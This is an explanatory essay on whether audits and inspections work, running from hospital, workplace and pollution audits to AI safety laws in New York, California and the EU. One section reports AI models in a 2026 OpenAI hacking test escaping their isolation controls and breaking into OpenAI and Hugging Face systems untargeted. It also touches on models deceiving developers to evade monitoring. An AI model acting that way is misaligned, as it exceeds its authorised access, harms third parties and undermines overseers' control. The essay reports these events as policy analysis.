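Studies in Dutch hospitals have examined internal audits, in which an organization's own staff check one another's departments. In *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care*, Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2013) designed an evaluation at Radboud University Medical Centre in Nijmegen because hospitals audited widely but knew little about the effects on staff or patients. Hospital boards told Gelderen et al. (2017) that their internal audits helped them identify safety problems and change hospital policy. Through interviews and site visits, auditors could pick up "soft signals" that were missing from the written reports, such as an unsafe culture or colleagues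 who didn't cooperate.

This is evidence that managers found the audits useful, but it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm. The missing soft signals also matter beyond hospitals, because a regulator who reads only the audit report learns less than the auditor knew and may miss what an experienced auditor would most like to pass on.

### Certificates and injury rates

A more direct test is to compare injuries at audited and unaudited workplaces. OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for safety management systems and later became the basis for ISO 45001. To be certified, a company had to set up certain procedures and satisfy an outside certification body. The standard did not require a low injury rate, so it relied entirely on process evidence.

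Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this existing difference from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group's injuries changed. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

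This is evidence against the view that such certificates are empty. The certificate gave buyers accurate information about the workplace, and getting it seems to have improved the workplace as well. But companies choose when to apply. If a new director who cares about safety replaces old machinery and applies for a certificate in the same year, injuries would fall after certification, and the estimated effect of the certificate would include some of the effect of the machinery.

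Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found safety gains among 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. If the same pattern held for major accidents, certification would help most where they are most likely, but better average safety performance is not direct evidence of fewer major accidents.

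Results from other countries are weaker. Among 5,147 Spanish companies, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse records. In an Iranian comparison of six companies, only one of the three certified companies became safer after certification. The difference could come from how strictly local certifiers worked, which companies applied, or how researchers adjusted for the risks of each industry.

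National figures are even harder to interpret because countries differ in their industries and laws as well as their audits. In *Twice as likely to die*, Wassenaar (2024) writes that New Zealanders are twice as likely as Australians to die at work, and seven times as likely as workers in the United Kingdom, and asks why auditing has not done more to help. These rates can show that auditing has not been enough, but not that it failed.

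### Inspections by lottery

Selecting workplaces for inspection at random is the clearest way to rule out the influence of companies' own choices. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, did this for some workplaces in high-injury industries. The inspectors worked for the government, which could also enforce the law.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited, using data from 1996 to 2006. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, reports that injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, jobs, credit ratings and company survival did not detectably change.

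Employers can influence injury claim records, for example by discouraging workers from reporting small injuries. But that should have raised the average cost of the remaining claims. Total cost fell much more than the number of claims, which suggests that the average claim became about 18% cheaper.

Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomized experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency randomly chose workplaces to inspect and had to find similar workplaces themselves. The Department of Labor therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and the evidence as moderate. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections like these save employers billions of dollars a year, a claim that assumes the result for 409 workplaces applies much more widely.

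A later study included 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, among which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used lotteries to choose which to inspect. In *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that workplaces picked by lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to cause days off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. If being picked had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Among workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

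Those figures are probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery did not select, which made the two groups more alike. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. At OSHA's average cost of about $3,400 per inspection, the two estimates imply that the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

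Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. The value of a check therefore depends partly on where it takes place, and a program's average can hide the fact that some visits achieved a great deal and others nothing.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these studies tested whether the checkers were telling the truth. An experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, did.

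In 1996 Gujarat's high court introduced compulsory environmental audits because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to be failing. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and reported the results to the plant and the Board.

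Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work. This incentive existed despite rules that limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could also lose their licenses.

Almost everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the samples. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them only as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

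Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
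- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

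Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The readings for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas, were very different:

| Particulate level at plants under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75 to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
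| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

The auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. If the cluster there had been real, for example because plants spent just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown it too.

Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report on particulates, but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 got clean reports, only 44% of the plants with clean reports would have complied, against 41% of all plants. Unlike the operator who tests the siren, these auditors were dishonest, but anyone who relied on their reports was nearly as badly informed.

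Across all eight pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at these plants were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the readings that auditors reported. This gap of 29 percentage points is the amount of false compliance, and it shrank by about 80%, to roughly 5 points, under the new rules.

In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Firms that hid bad results when a client was paying reported them when they had nothing to lose by it, so the new rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

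#### What happened to the pollution

More accurate reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decays, a measure of water pollution, it was 203 milligrams per liter among plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30.

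Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of less than 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most but were often still over the limit.

The regulator's habits explain this. It threatened to close the plant or ordered the electricity company to cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a much greater risk to a very dirty plant than to a slightly dirty one.

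#### How far to trust the result

A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report each year, and the new rules made little difference to that.

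The experiment also tested all the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The auditors' reported pollution levels rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus's start date was not randomized, so something else could have caused the rise.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors may gain more from a reputation for leniency than they lose from back-checks. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid too little, they still cannot afford to take the measurements. This argument rests on economic reasoning rather than an experimental result, but it should worry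 a regulator who plans to adopt only the cheapest part.

The scheme ran for only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate its cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, and call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries, but they think the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, as companies did in every audit market the researchers knew of in 2013. Employers also hire their own auditors for the bias audits New York City requires for hiring software.

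### What separates the results

| Checks | Who chose and paid the checker | What the checker examined | What could follow | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules (Duflo and colleagues) | The plant | Pollution, often on paper only | Closure or loss of power, mainly for extreme readings | 29 points of false compliance |
| Gujarat, new rules (Duflo and colleagues) | The researchers, from a common pool | Pollution, with back-checks | The same | False compliance down 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
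| Random OSHA inspections (Johnson and colleagues) | The government | The workplace | Government enforcement | 9% fewer serious injuries |
| OHSAS 18001 (Viswanathan and colleagues) | The company | The management system | Loss of the certificate | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

The evidence is strongest on who chooses and pays the auditor, because the Gujarat researchers changed this by lottery and could see the same firms behave differently. Certification is an exception, since injuries still seem to have fallen when companies paid for their own certificates. One reason may be that the certifier had less to hide, since the standard required only procedures and a company could pass honestly without a good injury record. The benefit could then have come from building the system, regardless of who inspected it.

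Audits are easier to check when someone can measure the outcome. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat the readings and catch auditors who had misreported them. Researchers could use injury counts to test certification and inspections independently, even though the certifiers weren't judging injuries. Where nobody can measure the outcome, as with a hospital's soft signals, a good audit and a bad one may produce the same report.

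The evidence that inspecting work is better than inspecting paper is less direct. Investigators often blame paper audits after accidents, and OSHA's inspectors, who visit workplaces, reduced injuries. But OSHA also had legal powers and chose whom to visit, so comparing its inspections with paper audits doesn't isolate the effect of looking at the work. Auditors can also turn an inspection into paperwork by inventing the numbers, as happened in Gujarat's old audits, which were supposed to consist of physical measurements.

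The Gujarat plants cleaned up because the regulator enforced its rules. Without penalties, better reports would probably have changed little, and how the regulator applied them determined which plants improved. Inside companies, audits similarly depend on a budget for repairs, so the specialists who told Allford that there was no money to fix findings were describing a serious problem. Even an independent, competent and honest auditor can achieve nothing if the company does not act on the report.

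### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

Researchers could detect these effects because injuries and pollution are common. Suppose each chemical site in a study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and inspections reduce that chance by 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 1,850 major accidents at the uninspected sites. With 1,000 sites in each group, that would take about 1,850 years. If inspections cut the risk in half, it would still take about 49 years.

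Researchers cannot assume that measures that prevent injuries also prevent disasters. A guard on a saw, for example, does not stop a night shift from starting a pump with a missing safety valve. Allford reports a popular belief in industry that injuries to individual workers have fallen dramatically while progress on major accidents has stalled. An agency that sends its inspectors to the sites with the most injuries could miss a refinery with few injuries but badly corroded pipes.

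The lesson about auditors' incentives probably carries over better, because it depends on who pays the auditor, not on how often accidents happen. Auditors may be even more tempted to report falsely when disasters are rare, because a false claim in a safety case might go unnoticed for decades, whereas a back-check in Gujarat could expose a false reading within a couple of weeks.

Parts of a safety case can be measured, though, and so back-checked. An independent team can start the fire pumps, test the gas detectors and inspect the insulation on a duct. The Nimrod safety case contained at least four false statements that a visit to the aircraft or its records would have exposed. Checking a random one in five of its factual claims would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one of those four.

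The same method doesn't work for the safety case's main conclusion. Nobody can measure the chance that a platform will explode next year, so a regulator can't pay an auditor a bonus for estimating it accurately. Two teams could estimate the risk separately and compare their answers, but they might make the same mistake, like the teams that wrote separate versions of a program.

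## 2021–2026: What the law requires AI developers to document

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI. It applies to programs that score or rank people for jobs and promotions, and the results of these programs are as easy to count as injuries or pollution. An employer may use such a program only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the test results and tell applicants about the program. These duties took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025).

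The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a program advances 200 of 400 men (50%) and 150 of 400 women (37.5%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the program, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

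An impact ratio is property evidence, and anyone with the applicants' data can recalculate it, but the result depends on which data the auditor uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers may leave out certain periods if they disclose this. If the program advanced 60 of the first 200 women and 90 of the next 200, and half of the men in both periods, an audit of the second period alone would truthfully report 0.90. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells a tool for these audits, list data reliability among the problems they met.

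### What 373 missing audits meant

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found audits posted by 18 employers and notices to applicants posted by 13.

The study could not show whether 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a program only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to programs whose score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its program qualifies and doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer that posts nothing may use no such program, may treat the score as one factor among several, or may be breaking the law. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to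 100%, if it covered only the 18.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the programs were fair. But an employer with a bad result could also have decided, without publishing an audit, that the law did not apply to its program, or stopped using the program. If it stopped, the law would have worked, but the published audits would not show it.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the review's finding that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the agency's own compliance reviews were inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency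 had found one. A notice from the comptroller, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

So a closer look could resolve some of the silence, but the agency seldom looked. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists limited proactive enforcement among the failings and reports that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Waiting for complaints works badly here because applicants can't complain about a program they have never heard of. Fines are only $500 to $1,500 per violation, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that ignored the law for a year could owe about $546,000 for one program if the agency caught it.

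The city could have avoided much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to file a statement, even if only one line saying that it uses no covered program. A missing statement would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements filed.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI leaves developers less room to exempt themselves. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Because the threshold for coverage is a number, a company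 can't avoid the law by arguing about whether a model "substantially assists" anyone, though it could still misstate how much computing it used.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous
- the safeguards it applies
- its use of outside assessors
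- its protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole the model would need
- the risks of using the model inside the company

With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

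None of the ten subjects requires property evidence. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, and complies by describing them. It must explain its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Property evidence appears only in the transparency report, where the developer summarizes its own results.

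#### Who reads the documents

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to assess them. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. A North Sea operator, by contrast, can't start operating until HSE accepts its safety case.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of document that the public doesn't see. One is a summary, normally sent every three months, of the risks from models a large developer uses internally. The other is a report of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office must review the incident reports and, from 2027, publish anonymized totals. SB 53 doesn't authorize it to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the data behind a summary.

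Employees are a more promising check. A developer may not punish staff who manage these risks for telling the attorney general about a substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Mechanics at RAF Kinloss could have corrected the Nimrod's safety case if anyone had shown it to them, and an AI developer's safety staff could similarly correct the framework their employer publishes.

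#### What a false statement costs

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

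A $1 million penalty is small for a company of this size. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue might learn from a test that honest reporting would delay a release at a cost of $30 million. A single penalty wouldn't outweigh that cost even if the state were certain to discover a dishonest report. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so the company could face several penalties. It could also lose customers or face private lawsuits, and those risks probably deter dishonesty more than the penalty does.

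The ban also covers only what a developer states. A developer that never runs tests that might give worrying results has nothing to misreport, and if it keeps its framework vague, it can skip those tests without breaking any promise.

A large developer can also owe a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, which makes it illegal to decouple the framework from its practice. This rule is strong, but it favors cautious drafting, because the attorney general can check a promise to have two outside teams attack a model's safeguards before release, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards where warranted" carries almost no risk of a penalty. Developers may also rewrite the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn about a weaker threshold up to a month after the change.

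#### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 an incident at OpenAI showed how narrow the definition of a reportable incident is. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of its models' hacking skills, run with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, though nobody had told them to target that company.

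SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody doesn't fit easily into any of these three. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. Lawyers could argue about whether escaping from a test environment counts as deception, and about what a hacking test is designed to elicit.

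The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. At the end of September he announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, using a power that doesn't come from SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). His office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The company is also accused of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

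These are allegations, and the case had barely begun by early December, but it shows two ways a state can go beyond the documents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deception and of public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct endangering a whole community. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company has written about itself, but in a deception claim the state can use published safety statements as evidence and compare them with what happened.

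Bonta has been building the staff for such work. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026 he was "beefing up" this expertise, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026).

### The European Union's Code of Practice

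The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the regulator much stronger powers. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents.

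The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a framework, as California does, and a Model Report for each model. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, part of the Commission, by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include the developer's test results, with random samples of the testers' prompts and the model's responses.

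This document comes closer to a safety case than any other that AI law requires, because it must include an argument connecting the evidence to a claim. The samples are valuable for the same reason as Gujarat's back-checks. A developer can summarize a thousand answers as "the model refused dangerous requests", and a reader with a random selection of them can judge whether the summary is fair. But the developer selects the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that the selection was fair or ask for more.

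The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can do without them if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules.

A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its Model Report. If the Office has doubts, it can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it. The fine for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying incorrect or misleading information can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million. If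 the chance of paying the maximum fine were above 10%, the expected fine would exceed the $30 million cost of the delay.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. In California, anyone can read the main documents, but the state has no special power to examine the evidence behind them.

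Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with these rules. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but four months is a short time in European enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, an earlier law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

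### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. The version legislators passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act relies on disclosure instead.

New York's act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, against 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

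Nobody in California has to read the frameworks, and a dedicated office could help with that. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and its staff are used to asking for the records behind a company's statements. But just as the regulators of aircraft and oil platforms needed staff who understood the machines, the new office will need people who understand AI models, and developers can pay them far more.

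### Which items a regulator could check

The table sorts the main required items by the kind of evidence they provide. Several consist of the developer's description of itself, so they are neither property nor process evidence until somebody checks them.

| Required item | Required by | Kind of evidence | Could a regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit with impact ratios | New York City | Property | Yes, with the applicants' data |
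| Danger thresholds and planned safeguards | California, New York State, EU Code | Developer's description | Only whether the developer keeps to them. Nobody has an agreed way to show that a threshold is right |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | California | Developer's description of property evidence | Only with the underlying tests, which California would have to obtain by subpoena |
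| Test results with sample answers | EU Code | Property | Largely, since the AI Office can repeat the tests |
| Reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | EU Code | Argument by the developer | The logic, yes. The risk itself, no |
| Part played by outside evaluators | California, EU Code | Process | Yes, by asking the evaluators |
| Protection of model weights | California, EU Code | Process, or property if someone attacks the defenses | Yes, by inspection or a test attack |
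| Who is responsible for which risks | California, EU Code | Process | Yes, from records and interviews, though these may not show who really decides |
| Risks of internal use | California | Developer's description | Hardly, because outsiders can't see the use |
| Incident reports | California, New York State, EU | Property, as a record of service | Partly. Victims and employees can reveal a missing report |
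| Release date, languages and intended uses | California | Developer's description | Easily, but it says little about safety |

The items that are easiest to check, such as a release date, tend to matter least. The claims most relevant to a catastrophe concern how a model would behave in rare circumstances, and tests of models have limits. The main exceptions are the security of the weights and the test results, about which a determined regulator could learn a great deal.

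California and Europe differ here mostly in the access they give officials. An official in California and one in Brussels might read identical claims about a test, but only the one in Brussels could order a second test. If the AI Office rarely did so, the California and EU documents would be about equally useful, as New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests.

### The case for disclosure first

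The strongest defense of laws like SB 53 is that they collect evidence for better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, makes this case. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify the claims. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

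This argument has some historical support. The Robens committee could cite its accident figures only because someone had recorded the accidents and compared them with the law. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. If every developer must report incidents, officials may learn within a few years which failures recur, and could then write specific rules for them. Published frameworks also commit a company to a position on a particular date, which helps anyone who later wants to know what the company knew and promised.

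Verification is the weaker half. SB 53 gives the state information without a subpoena, through sources such as whistleblowers, incident reports and public complaints, but no routine way to test a claim that nobody has complained about. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, writing that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail required in frameworks as an open choice, and that choice will largely determine whether a framework contains anything to verify.

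Disclosure can also produce misleading evidence. If only careful companies report their incidents fully, the public totals will make them look more dangerous than careless ones. Outside researchers won't be able to correct for this because the state will publish anonymized totals. The hazard log has the same fault, since its score gets worse after an engineer adds ten new hazards.

Several contributors have changed jobs since they worked on the report. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the documents. Another works at Anthropic and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI, both of which the law covers.

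One could test the case for disclosure after a few years by asking which decisions changed because of something a company first revealed under SB 53. The office's first yearly report, due from January 2027, will allow an early check.

### Proposals for evidence before release

British legislators want to go further than disclosure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, finds ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests models, but no law on frontier AI. The institute relies on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a developer disagree about the model's safety.

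Two of the gaps directly concern documents. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. Other gaps include the lack of compulsory incident reports and of any power to stop a release. The gaps depend on one another, because evidence submitted before release does little unless the reader can test it and act on the result. Britain's offshore regime combines advance evidence with the power to test it and act on what the tests show.

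The committee suggests combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for users, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm resembles the goal-setting law that followed Robens and would raise the same question of how a developer shows that it has done enough.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI safety on 30 November. Byrne (2026) writes in his transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that the principles Burnham set out that day drew on many of those in the report. Burnham also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. Faster development would make a British safety case regime harder to run. Offshore operators can go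 five years between full reviews of their safety cases, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

The US Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

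The federal proposals treat evidence differently. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI is backing it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the nearest American equivalent to HSE's acceptance. Approval would be informative to the public only if the regulator were willing and able to refuse it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

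A similar idea appears in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal that compares AI developers with banks, nuclear plants and weapons factories. Within six months, federal agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies and see decisions as developers made them. They could learn which teams are careful and which cut corners. Downer thought aviation regulators depended on this kind of personal knowledge. But examiners could also grow too close to the people they watch, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly such knowledge works when the manufacturer does most of the judging.

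Rubio-Licht reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested in July a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. Companies that pay into a common fund don't have to hire their own examiners, which helped keep the auditors in Gujarat honest. But the Gujarat scheme also assigned auditors at random and rechecked their work. An AI standards body would need an equivalent of both safeguards, run by someone other than its members.

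## 2025–2026: Auditing AI developers when model behavior cannot be verified

Most tests in AI developers' safety documents are behavioral, meaning that people or programs give a model tasks and judge its answers. These tests are good at showing that a model can do something. If it writes a program that breaks into a bank's computers, it clearly has that skill. The tests are much worse at showing that a model will never do something. In 2025 and 2026 this problem strengthened the case for auditing the company as well as the model.

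### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no dangerous behavior. A model with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would pass all those tests about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that it would fail less than once a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

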